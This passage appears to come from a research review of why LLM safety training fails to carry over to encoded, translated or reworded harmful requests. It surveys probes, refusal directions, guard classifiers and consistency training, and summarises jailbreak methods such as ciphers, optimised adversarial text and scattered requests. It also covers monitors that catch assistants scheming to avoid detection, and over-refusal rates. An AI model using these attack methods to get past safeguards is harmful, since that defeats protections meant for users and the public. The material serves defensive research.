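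Wang and colleagues found that training a model to reason about a request before replying improved its resistance to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described a similar approach for o1, an early reasoning model, and reported that it generalized strongly to safety situations unlike those in training. In one published example, o1 decoded a request in its written reasoning, recognised that it broke the rules and declined. Decoding a request first puts it into plain language, where refusals already work well, so in principle this approach could protect against any encoding the model can read. But OpenAI gave no success rates for encodings held out of training, and one example can't show how reliably a model decodes a request before answering.

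## Why can a model understand a transformed request and still fail to refuse it?

Li and colleagues tested whether decoding a request first restores a model's refusals. They used harmless examples to teach Gemma-7B, a small open model, the form of writing they had invented. When the model answered harmful requests in this form directly, it gave unsafe replies to 49% of them. When it had to write out each request in plain English first, the rate fell to 21%, close to its 18% for requests originally written in plain English. So the model could read the requests and refuse them, but reading them did not reliably lead to a refusal.

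### How ability and safety carried over

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ordinary tasks in the new form and varied how many of the training examples were harmful. The benchmark scores below are averages over three standard tests of knowledge, science and maths:

| Harmful share of training examples | Benchmarks, plain (%) | Benchmarks, new form (%) | Attack success, plain (%) | Attack success, new form (%) |
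|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 70.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| None | 59.7 | 59.6 | 1.7 | 40.3 |
| 10% | 51.9 | 57.9 | 3.7 | 67.7 |
| 20% | 55.4 | 55.7 | 5.3 | 79.7 |

After training on harmless examples alone, the model answered rewritten questions as well as plain ones, though its scores on plain questions had dropped by about 11 points. Its refusals transferred to the new form much less well. The gap was similar for two other artificial forms when a tenth of the training examples were harmful. Using a larger model did not help. Llama3-70B gave unsafe replies to 2% of harmful requests in plain English and 63% in the new form.

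Benchmark questions are unlike harmful requests, so Li and colleagues also wrote harmless requests that matched the harmful ones in topic, structure and length. Four models fulfilled the harmless requests almost as often in the new form as in plain English, with the rate falling by 0.7 to 4.4 points. The same change of form raised the models' rate of unsafe replies to the harmful requests by 51 to 64 points.

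A model also needs less understanding to comply with a request than to do well on a benchmark. When Li and colleagues damaged the rewritten text at random, Llama3-8B's benchmark scores fell to 1% or less, but it still gave unsafe replies to 45% of harmful requests. A near-zero benchmark score in a given form is therefore weak evidence that a model can't be misused through requests in that form.

The comparison between ability and safety is a little unfair, because the model was trained on ordinary tasks in the new form but not on refusals in that form. Li and colleagues found that adding refusal examples in plain English lowered attack success in the new form from 40.3% to 38.3%, while adding the same examples in the new form lowered it to 8.3%. But the model already refused almost every harmful request in plain English, so it may have had little left to learn from the plain examples. A fairer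 test would use a model that starts out unsafe in both forms.

### Three ways to look inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Let h(x) be the activations for request x at a chosen layer and token.

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads these activations and leaves the model unchanged. It computes:

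score(x) = w·h(x) + b

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that harmful training examples score higher than harmless ones. They usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. A high AUC means the activations contain information about harm, but the model may not use that information.

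A refusal direction comes from simple subtraction:

v = average of h(x) over harmful requests − average of h(x) over harmless requests

To test whether v affects behaviour, researchers add a multiple of it to the model's activations and check whether the model then refuses harmful requests that it used to answer.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two versions of a request and copy some activations from the first run into the second. If the behaviour in the second run changes, the copied activations help cause that behaviour.

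Li and colleagues trained probes to detect harm in plain English requests, then tested them on rewritten requests without retraining. In the middle layers of Llama3-8B, AUC was about 99% on plain requests and 80% on rewritten ones. In the earliest layers, the probes did no better than chance on rewritten requests. The model therefore represented harm in the rewritten requests, but in later layers and less clearly than in plain ones.

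Patching activations from each plain harmful request into the run on its rewritten version cut attack success from 52% to 2% in a model trained only on harmless examples. In a model trained on data that was one-tenth harmful examples, it cut attack success from 68% to 8%.

So the later parts of the network can still produce a refusal if they receive the usual activations, and much of the failure comes from the different activations they receive when the request is in a new form. Li and colleagues conclude that the new form engages the model's normal safety processing less strongly, and that this contributes directly to the unsafe replies, but they do not claim to have identified the whole mechanism.

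The patch can't show that a weak harm signal in particular caused the failure to refuse, because the copied activations come from the same request in plain English and also carry its topic, wording and language. Li and colleagues report no control patch from the matched harmless requests. If that patch had also restored refusals, something other than harm would have been responsible. The drop to 80% AUC could mean either that the harm signal is weaker in the new form, or that it is equally strong but in a direction that the plain-English probe partly misses. A second probe trained on rewritten requests would help to distinguish these cases.

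### Registering harm without refusing

A model can also clearly represent a request as harmful and still comply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two points in the prompt. At the end of the user's request, activations for harmful requests tended to cluster together whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that chat software adds, activations clustered by whether the model refused.

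They also asked models whether particular harmless requests could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction made the models decline harmless requests, but usually didn't change the answer. Some jailbreaks got models to comply with harmful requests by suppressing the refusal signal, while the harm signal stayed strong.

After a model understands a request, refusing it depends on at least two more steps. The request has to activate the model's harm signal, and that signal has to trigger a refusal. An unfamiliar form could disrupt either step.

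### The same signal in different languages

Languages are a useful comparison because pretraining has already linked many of them. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages. They call a language safety-aligned if the model already refuses harmful requests in it reliably.

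Refusal directions from different languages were nearly parallel, and a direction from one safety-aligned language worked in the others. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced its compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most languages, and the German and Thai directions did about as well. The main exception was Yoruba, where the English direction lowered compliance only from 58% to 28%.

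*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeated this test on Qwen2.5-14B. The English direction lowered compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. At the layer used for the test, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, though the two were more alike several layers later. Comparing directions at a single layer can therefore miss a signal that the model forms at another layer.

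*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured how often three models refused harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. They still refused fewer than 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

Aziz and colleagues built a harm score from high-resource languages. It also separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, with an AUC above 85% in most cases, but harmful requests scored lower overall in those languages. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 6. In English, harmful requests score 7 to 10 and harmless ones 0 to 3. In another language, harmful requests score 4 to 5 and harmless ones 0 to 2. The score separates the two kinds of request perfectly in each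 language, an AUC of 100%, but the model refuses every harmful request in English and none in the other language.

If low harm scores were the only problem, raising them would fix it. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' activations, using 64 labelled examples from each low-resource language, and strengthened the harm signal whenever the classifier labelled a request harmful. Refusals of harmful requests rose to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only to 12.7%. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) also argues that the safety signal in such languages is recoverable rather than absent.

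The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% were harmful requests that the classifier missed. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier caught but the model answered anyway, even with the strengthened signal. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two. Where the model answered a request that the classifier had caught, the added signal may have been too weak, or a later step may have failed.

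### Harm or harmful-sounding words?

A high AUC may also overstate how well a model recognises harm. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a probe on English and tested it in nine other languages. With ordinary harmless requests for comparison, AUC on Qwen2.5-7B was at least 97.7% in every language. They then used harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as a question about killing weeds resembles one about killing a person:

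| Language | AUC, ordinary harmless requests (%) | AUC, harmless requests that sound harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| French | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Hindi | 100.0 | 93.1 |
| Telugu | 99.8 | 79.1 |
| Swahili | 99.1 | 78.6 |
| Amharic | 97.7 | 56.1 |

A second model showed nearly the same pattern. Poor translation does not seem to be the main cause, because the Telugu and Vietnamese translations had similar quality scores, yet AUC fell by about 21 points in Telugu and 2 in Vietnamese. Balani and Panda describe the composition of their harder test set inconsistently, so the exact figures need checking. Still, the results suggest that a model can detect a harmful topic in Amharic without being able to distinguish a dangerous request from a safe one that sounds similar. Raising the harm signal would then make the model refuse more of both.

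Probes can have similar problems in English. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes with more than 98% accuracy on familiar data lost 15 to 99 points on unfamiliar data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Li and colleagues' matched requests rule out some shortcuts, such as topic and length, but if a matched pair differs in only a few telling words, a probe could still rely on those.

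### Shared safety pathways

Miao and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that carry safety signals from layer to layer. They first found neurons that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together or if changing one changed the other. They call the resulting chains of neurons safety pathways.

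Miao and colleagues found that each of the nine other languages they studied shared some of its pathways with English. To test whether these shared pathways cause refusals, they disrupted them and measured how often attacks succeeded in the other languages. The success rate rose from 31% to 53% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3-8B. Disrupting the same number of randomly chosen pathways changed the rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. Languages that shared more pathways with English were also safer before the disruption.

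Miao and colleagues then trained only the parameters linked to the English safety pathways, using translated requests with safe replies. In one test on Gemma 2 9B, they left one language at a time out of the training and tested the model in that language. Across five such languages, the average attack success rate fell from 3.7% to 0.7% on one set of harmful requests and from 10.1% to 3.9% on another. After training, the model also used more of the shared pathways in the other languages.

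This is good evidence that refusals in different languages rely on some of the same parts of the network. It's weaker evidence that these shared parts explain the transfer, because the held-out test had no comparison in which other parts were trained, and ordinary multilingual training has also carried over well to new languages. The paper's experiments don't give a reliable transfer ratio, because their starting rates for the same languages differ.

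### Can the harm signal predict transfer?

Together, these results suggest a hypothesis: safety training carries over to a new form to the extent that the form activates the same internal harm signal as plain language. This is the shared-meaning route to wider protection, with something measurable added. Let s be a model's harm score and c the score above which it refuses plain requests. For a form t that the model can read, the hypothesis predicts:

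attack success in form t = share of harmful requests x with s(t(x)) below c

over-refusal in form t = share of harmless requests x with s(t(x)) above c

If safety training on other forms lowers the harm score at which the model refuses from c to c′, the model will also refuse harmful requests in form t that score between c′ and c. It will still not refuse those that score below c′, however well it can read them.

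The strictest version of the hypothesis, that activating the harm signal is enough to make a model refuse, is probably wrong. Zhao and colleagues found jailbreaks that worked while the harm signal stayed strong, though those jailbreaks did more than change the form of a request. Qwen's remaining failures in low-resource languages are also evidence against the strict version. The evidence better fits a weaker version, in which a transformed request must activate the harm signal, and may also need to preserve that signal's link to refusal, for the model to refuse.

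Even the weaker version would be wrong if training on other forms protected a model against harmful requests in a form that barely activated the harm signal, without also making it refuse harmless requests more often. It would be much less convincing if researchers restored only the harm signal in many unfamiliar forms and the model still rarely refused.

Perhaps many habits that models learn after pretraining are tied to familiar forms, and the weak harm signal is one case of this. Li and colleagues found that their new form made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to side with a user over the correct answer (68.7% of the time, up from 52.0%) and to give stereotyped answers (15.7%, up from 2.0%). Neither behaviour obviously depends on recognising harmful requests.

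Mintun and colleagues could predict an image classifier's error from distances they had measured in another network. The nearest equivalent for refusals is to compare published scores for how cleanly a model separates harmful from harmless requests in each language with how often it refuses the harmful ones. Across five languages, the rank correlation between the two is 1.0 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.9 for Qwen2.5-14B, but only 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B.

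Yoruba largely accounts for the two low values. Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, yet its separation score was higher in Yoruba. Wang, Wang and colleagues say this is because harmful requests in Yoruba form a tight cluster, which raises the score even though the cluster is poorly separated from the harmless one. The score also ignores where requests fall relative to the cut-off, so it's a poor measure of what the hypothesis describes. All four correlations concern how safe a model already is, not how much safer it becomes after training on other forms.

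Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly with Neuwinger and colleagues' 16 held-out languages, by measuring harm scores in each language before safety training and checking whether they predict the later fall in attack success. If the hypothesis is right, Apertus-8B's scores should be weak in Zulu and Hausa, where the training helped little, and stronger in Georgian, where it helped a great deal.

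The same test would work for encodings, where it could also distinguish the hypothesis from an explanation based on similarity. If the spread of protection depends on how similar the forms are, results for a held-out encoding should vary with which encodings were in training. If it depends on the harm signal instead, they should vary mainly with the held-out encoding itself. Long and colleagues' results look more like the second pattern, but the instructions common to all their formats could also have produced it.

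## Does a wider mix of attacks in training protect against new kinds?

If safety training protects a model mainly against requests like those in its training data, a developer could train on every published rewording style, language, encoding and jailbreak, and add new ones as they appear. Image classifiers trained on more varied edits usually kept more of their improvement when tested on distortions unlike those edits.

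A wider mix of attacks might help only by covering more cases, since training on each added family would protect against that family and its close relatives. But a model trained on many families might also learn something general that it could not learn from any single family, such as judging a request by its meaning, because the examples have little else in common.

Training cannot cover every family of attacks, because people can always invent another. To be safe against a truly new family, a model has to learn the general lesson that it should refuse harmful requests whatever their form. Long and colleagues trained a model on seven encodings and found it still unsafe in an eighth, which suggests that it had not learned this lesson, though some of their figures are hard to reconcile.

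### Many variants of a few attacks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, accepted that new attacks will appear and asked how quickly a developer can respond. For each of six jailbreak strategies, they collected as few as one successful example, and a language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. They fine-tuned a guard model, Llama Guard 2, on these attacks and an equal number of ordinary user messages. The guard screened requests to three chatbots, all of which now have successors.

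After training on one example of each strategy, average attack success fell more than 240-fold (99.6%) on new attacks that used the same strategies, and more than 15-fold (93.6%) on variants absent from training. If both sets of attacks had started at the same success rate, the transfer ratio, meaning the drop on the variants divided by the drop on the trained strategies, would be about 0.94. That ratio makes the two results look more alike than they are. From a starting rate of 30%, attack success would fall to about 0.1% for the trained strategies and about 2% for the variants.

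Much of the protection came from the variety that machine-made variants added to the training data. Peng and colleagues trained one guard with variants from 1,000 generation attempts per strategy, and another on the observed examples alone, repeated until the dataset was the same size. Attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time against the first guard and 12% of the time against the second, averaged over the trained strategies and the unseen variants.

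The "unseen variants" were not new families, however. For one strategy, the test attacks were longer than those in training. For another, they placed the harmful request in a different kind of document. The cipher strategy came closest to a new family, because the guard was trained on two encodings and tested on a third. But all three encodings replace a message's characters one at a time, so the third is a new family only on a narrow definition.

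The 15-fold reduction is an average over six strategies, so it could hide a failure on the cipher. If all six strategies started at the same success rate and every remaining success came from the cipher, cipher attacks would still succeed at 6 × 6.4%, or about 38%, of their original rate, which is a large fall. But if cipher attacks started at less than about 38% of the average rate, they might not have become less successful at all. We therefore can't conclude from the average that protection carried over to the new encoding.

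Even a large fall in successful cipher attacks would be hard to interpret. The language model often wrote poor attacks, and one of its encoded messages decoded to a muddled request without the intended harmful content. A guard trained on such messages could learn to treat encoded text itself as suspicious. The fine-tuned guard refused only slightly more harmless messages than before, but Peng and colleagues measured this on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which probably include few encoded messages. They also note that the guard's training included messages from the same collection, which probably helped it on this test.

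### Is the mix more than the sum of its parts?

A stricter test leaves a whole kind of attack out of training. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on ordinary safe and unsafe conversations, then tested it on seven kinds of failure left out of its training. This helps show whether the guard learned something general or only recognises the kinds of failure it was trained on. One of the seven was jailbreaks, and the others were misbehaviour by the assistant, such as extreme flattery or insecure code.

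With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the guard caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in training, but only 46.3% of the jailbreaks and an average of 31.3% across the seven kinds of failure.

Feng and colleagues then left out each kind in turn and compared two ways of training on the other six. In the first, they trained six separate guards, each with one extra kind, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the second, they trained a single guard on all six kinds together. Both approaches benefit if one of the six resembles the kind left out, so any advantage for the single guard should come from learning the six together.

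The single guard was much better at catching assistants that secretly used tools and those that schemed to avoid detection. For most of the other kinds, the two approaches caught similar shares. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some unfamiliar failures, but that developers should not rely on it alone.

This comparison may understate the value of variety, because six guards that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%, while the single guard had to stay at 1%. A single guard that catches as many failures with fewer false alarms is already an improvement. The result applies to changes of form only by analogy, since most of the seven kinds differ in what the assistant does wrong.

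In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying the form alone. They presented 1,000 safety cases in up to five formats: a user's prompt, an assistant's reply, a longer conversation, a log of one AI agent's actions, and a log of several agents working together. They trained a small guard model to classify each version and to represent versions of the same case similarly. Its F1 score rose by an average of 45 points on three tests with unfamiliar formats or rules, and fell by only 0.35 points on standard tests of prompts and replies.

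Pham and colleagues say that an unseen format need not belong to a new family. One of their tests uses agent logs with an unfamiliar layout, but the training data already included agent logs. In the other two, the guard must apply a policy supplied with the text. The 45-point gain is measured against the guard before any of this training, so some of it may come from the extra data or the new training objectives rather than the number of formats. F1 combines missed harm and false alarms, so we cannot tell from a higher score how many harmless cases the guard blocked.

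### Training on one family at a time

A wider mix of attacks would matter much less if training on undisguised requests could teach a model to resist disguised ones. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AttentionSwitch* with a defence that leaves a chatbot's weights unchanged. It adds small controls that strengthen or weaken the output of a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens.

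Obidov and colleagues trained the controls on 15 harmful requests paired with refusals and 15 harmless requests paired with normal answers. In the main experiment, the harmful requests came equally from three families: plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, and requests with extra text that an algorithm had optimised to get around refusals. They then repeated the training with all 15 harmful requests from a single family.

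The study tested five chatbots on nine kinds of attack. After training on plain requests alone, the chatbots rejected 96.4% of the attacks, compared with 96.6% after training on all three families. The table shows attack success rates, calculated from the published rejection rates and averaged over the five chatbots, for four of the attacks and for all nine. An attacking model wrote the "machine-rewritten" requests, which were never in the training data. The over-refusal test uses harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to shoot a goal in football.

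| Harmful examples in training | Plain (%) | Human-written jailbreaks (%) | Optimised text (%) | Machine-rewritten (%) | All nine attacks (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.6 | 42.8 | 30.5 | 51.1 | 28.8 | 8.6 |
| Plain only | 0.7 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 10.3 |
| Human-written only | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 11.1 |
| Optimised text only | 0.9 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 11.4 |
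| All three | 0.3 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 10.1 |

Training on plain requests alone gave most of the available protection. Against human-written jailbreaks, it gave 89% as much protection as training on such jailbreaks. Over-refusal rose by less than 2 points, so the chatbots had not simply started refusing everything.

The choice of attack family mattered more than the number of families. Training on human-written jailbreaks alone worked better across all nine attacks combined than training on the three-family mixture. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded twice as often after training on the mixture as after training on plain requests, although a third of the mixture's harmful examples were jailbreaks of this kind. Two of the five chatbots account for nearly all of those successes with the mixture.

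The total stayed at 15 harmful examples, so the mixture contained only five from each family, and a different five might have given a different result. Adding examples helped more than spreading the same number over more families. With 60 harmful examples from the three families, attack success across all nine attacks fell to about 1%, though over-refusal rose to 13.0%.

For attacks like these, a developer may need much less transformed training data than the case for breadth suggests. The five chatbots already refused about 90% of plain harmful requests, and Obidov and colleagues built the training replies from the chatbots' own refusals, so the training mostly strengthened existing behavior. This fits the idea that safety training can lower the harm score at which a model refuses.

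But none of the nine attacks is a translation or an encoding. Most of them add text to a request that stays in readable English, so the model can still recognise the harmful wording. Li and colleagues taught a model an invented form of writing and found that training it on extra refusals in plain English barely improved its safety in that form, while training it on refusals written in that form helped greatly. Transformed data probably helps most with forms in which the model recognises harm poorly.

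The attacks in the table were also not tuned against the defence. In a separate test, Obidov and colleagues tuned two of them, optimised text and machine rewriting, against chatbots defended with plain examples only. Their average success rate rose from 5.3% to 14.8%, still below the 40.8% against undefended chatbots. A low success rate for an unfamiliar but fixed attack can therefore overstate how safe a model will be once attackers adapt.

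### The broadest published training

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic guard system trained on a very wide mix of examples. One classifier screens requests and another screens replies as the assistant writes them. A language model generated the training examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. The researchers then added variants by translating and paraphrasing the examples, changing the system prompt and applying known jailbreak techniques.

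Some of the unseen variants in *Rapid Response* combined changes of form. In one, a gradual, multi-message attack was also encoded. A guard that handles each change separately could still fail when two occur together. The published averages don't separate these combinations from the simpler variants, so we can't tell from them whether training on the individual changes is enough.

Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and transformations absent from the training augmentation, including some entirely new attacks. The classifiers reduced the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to less than 5%. This drop is unlikely to mean that the requests were unreadable, because the researchers had discarded attempts that failed against a model trained only to be helpful. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude.ai traffic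 by 0.38 percentage points, and by more on questions about chemistry.

This is the best evidence here that broad training can protect against unfamiliar forms, although breadth was only one of several ingredients. In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained on more transformations generally caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. Larger classifiers and more training data also helped. All the test attempts sought answers to ten questions about chemical weapons, the subject the classifiers had trained on, so only the forms were new.

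The reply classifier did better than the request classifier on the held-out attempts. A likely reason is that a strangely written request can still produce a plainly written reply. If so, some of the protection came from checking the reply and would have remained with less augmentation.

People can also look for weaknesses that a fixed test set misses. Sharma and colleagues had invited outside testers to attack an earlier prototype, offering up to $15,000. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful questions in a subject. None of them found a method that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype was impractical because it would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

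### New attacks on a broadly trained guard

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that continued testing found two kinds of attack that could get past the earlier design. One scattered a harmful request through a longer text so that no part looked harmful, and the other had the model disguise its reply. This is an example of the objection to breadth, because people still found attacks that worked after very wide training.

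However, the new attacks also made the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49.0% with the other. An attack that gets past the guard is less useful to someone planning harm if it makes the model answer badly. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers might find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

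Cunningham and colleagues addressed the problem by having a classifier read the request and the reply together, rather than by training on a longer list of attacks. It was the kind of classifier they already used for requests, with no special training for the new task. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. At the earlier rate they would have found about 4, so chance could explain the difference. The share of ordinary traffic refused fell from 0.073% to 0.038%.

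The final version adds a classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations. Testers found 1 serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts and no universal jailbreak, and the system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. However, experts outside the testing programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using substantial effort and automated tools, so the safeguard had made successful attacks harder but not impossible.

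### Guard models compared with the assistant's own training

In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned the assistant itself on attacks that had succeeded. The improvement did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code, which is partly why they turned to guard models.

They also compared the two approaches on a sample of the testers' requests. A model with no safety training answered 16% of them harmfully, a safety-trained model answered 14%, and the safety-trained model with both classifiers answered 0.5%. The first two rates are low, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of many requests to get them past the classifiers. The comparison favours the classifiers because they had been trained specifically on the dangerous subjects in the test.

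A guard model does have the practical advantage that a developer can train it on huge numbers of strange inputs without spoiling the assistant's answers, because it only has to produce a score. Training the chatbot itself can make its answers much worse. When Obidov and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train five chatbots on their 30 mixed examples, the chatbots rejected 96.1% of attacks, about as many as with the researchers' own method. But they gave helpful replies to only 24.6% of harmless instructions, compared with 97.7% under that method, and four of the five fell to roughly chance level on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

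Fine-tuning on thirty examples repeated eight times shows little about what careful fine-tuning can do, though. Neuwinger and colleagues used far more data, including many harmless requests, and the refusals carried over to most of the languages they had left out of training. So the results don't establish that guard models inherently generalize better, since researchers have also given them broader training and can adjust their thresholds afterwards.

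The over-refusal rates are not comparable either. Anthropic's figures of well under 1% are for ordinary traffic, while the roughly 10% in the *AttentionSwitch* experiments is for harmless requests chosen because they sound harmful. A guard could also block nearly every harmless message in Morse code and still have a tiny refusal rate on ordinary traffic, because hardly anyone writes to a chatbot that way. Feng and colleagues tested their basic guard on 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili, an unfamiliar form, and it flagged none. But that guard had not been trained on a wide mix of attacks, and training on many strange-looking attacks could make a guard more likely to flag harmless text because it looks strange.

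## Do other methods reach further than adding transformed copies?

Models can usually refuse a harmful request written in plain language, and some methods try to make better use of that ability instead of covering more forms. Consistency training teaches a model to treat an altered prompt as it treats the plain one. Safety reasoning has the model think a request through in writing before it replies. Input rewriting first turns the request into plain language so that a model can judge that version.

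### Matching replies or matching activations

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compare two kinds of consistency training. Both start from pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is a plain request, and the wrapped prompt is the same request with extra text that should make no difference. For safety training, they kept pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one.

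Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the model's replies. The model first replies to the clean prompt, and training then makes that same reply more likely after the wrapped prompt. If the reply y consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises:

BCT loss = −sum over j of log p(yⱼ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens of y)

BCT is nearly the same as data augmentation. The wrapped prompt is a transformed copy, and the model's own refusal is the target response. Irpan and colleagues say that BCT can be seen as adding jailbroken versions of existing refusal examples. The main difference is that the current model writes the replies, so they reflect its rules and abilities instead of those of an older model. There is little theoretical reason to expect BCT to reach further than augmentation, since consistency training and augmentation led to the same penalty in the linear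 model.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works inside the model. Let h(l, t) be the activations at layer l and token t during training, and h₀(l, t) the activations of a frozen copy from before training. The loss is:

ACT loss = average over l and t of ‖h(l, t) on the wrapped prompt − h₀(l, t) on the clean prompt‖²

Experiments with copying activations gave good reason to hope that ACT would do better. When Li and colleagues copied activations from a plain harmful request into the model as it processed the rewritten version, most of the model's refusals came back. ACT trains a model to produce such activations by itself. Irpan and colleagues first tried the copying on Gemma 2 2B, a small model, with questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The model resisted the suggestion 49% of the time without copying, 65% with copying at one layer, and 86% with copying at every layer.

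But ACT is better suited to added text than to a change of form. It compares activations only over the text that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically. If a hint is added in front of a question, both prompts still end with the whole question. But a question in Morse code has no words in common with the original, so the two prompts might share only the formatting markers at the end, which would leave ACT almost nothing to compare.

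### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues trained five models, the largest being Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off. They trained each model on between 830 and 1,330 pairs covering several kinds of jailbreak.

They also tried two alternatives. One was ordinary fine-tuning on replies from an older model, which is close to plain augmentation. The other was DPO, with the reply to the clean prompt preferred over the reply to the wrapped prompt.

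In the table, the first two columns are attack success rates on two sets of jailbreaks. The last two are refusals of harmless requests, which follow from the published answer rates:

| Training | ClearHarm (%) | WildguardTest (%) | Refused: harmless but sounds harmful (%) | Refused: harmless but looks like a jailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| Older model's replies | 11.2 | 13.9 | 17.4 | 12.5 |
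| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 16.3 | 36.2 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 4.8 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 22.1 | 26.9 |

BCT almost eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, but the model then refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Some of the protection therefore probably came from the model reacting to the style rather than to the harmful content. ACT gave much less protection and caused far fewer of these refusals. Using both methods together did about as well as BCT alone.

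The over-refusal tests are small (86 and 105 prompts). Developers would normally train on harmless requests that look harmful, but Irpan and colleagues did not. They expect that adding such examples would fix the over-refusal. They chose the training settings by a score that weighed safety against helpfulness, and both effects were milder under some other settings.

The most direct evidence on whether consistency training beats augmentation is Irpan and colleagues' comparison of BCT with ordinary fine-tuning on three models. On Gemini, BCT was safer but refused more of the harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. On Gemma 3 4B, ordinary fine-tuning was safer, with an attack success rate on ClearHarm of 3.9%, compared with 33.7% after BCT, but it led the model to refuse 18.1% of those harmless requests, compared with 7.6% after BCT. Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern as the 4B model. Because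 the safer method also refused more in each case, the two methods seem to have struck different balances between safety and helpfulness, and neither was clearly better.

Irpan and colleagues tested a mixture of attacks, some of kinds that appeared in training and some not, and give no separate results for the two groups. Their results therefore don't show how far the protection spread. Attack success could have fallen a lot on the familiar kinds and only a little on the unfamiliar ones.

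### Learning from the model's current replies

BCT fixes its target replies before training begins. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* proposes a version in which they are never fixed. It uses two copies of one model, a student that changes during training and a teacher that doesn't. The student replies to the altered prompt. The teacher, which receives the clean prompt, then scores how likely it would have been to write each token of that reply. For token yⱼ, the gap is:

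gap = log p(yⱼ | altered prompt, earlier tokens) under the student − log p(yⱼ | clean prompt, earlier tokens) under the teacher

Training lowers the average gap over replies that the student itself writes, so the student gets feedback on its current mistakes. BCT, by contrast, shows a model only good replies.

The researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests and jailbroken versions of them, then tested the models on 100 other requests. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, both methods brought attack success from 32–38% down to 4% or less. The researchers then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. It succeeded about 12% and 4% of the time against two Qwen models trained with BCT, compared with 0% and 1% after on-policy training. (The paper gives conflicting averages for BCT over all three models, 5% in one place and 13% in another. Both are higher than the on-policy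 average.)

On-policy training also did much less damage. BCT reduced one model, gpt-oss-20b, to single-digit accuracy on tests of science, maths and following instructions, and made it refuse far more often, while the on-policy version kept much more of its ability on those tests. On-policy training needs more computing power, because the student must write new replies at every step and the teacher must score them.

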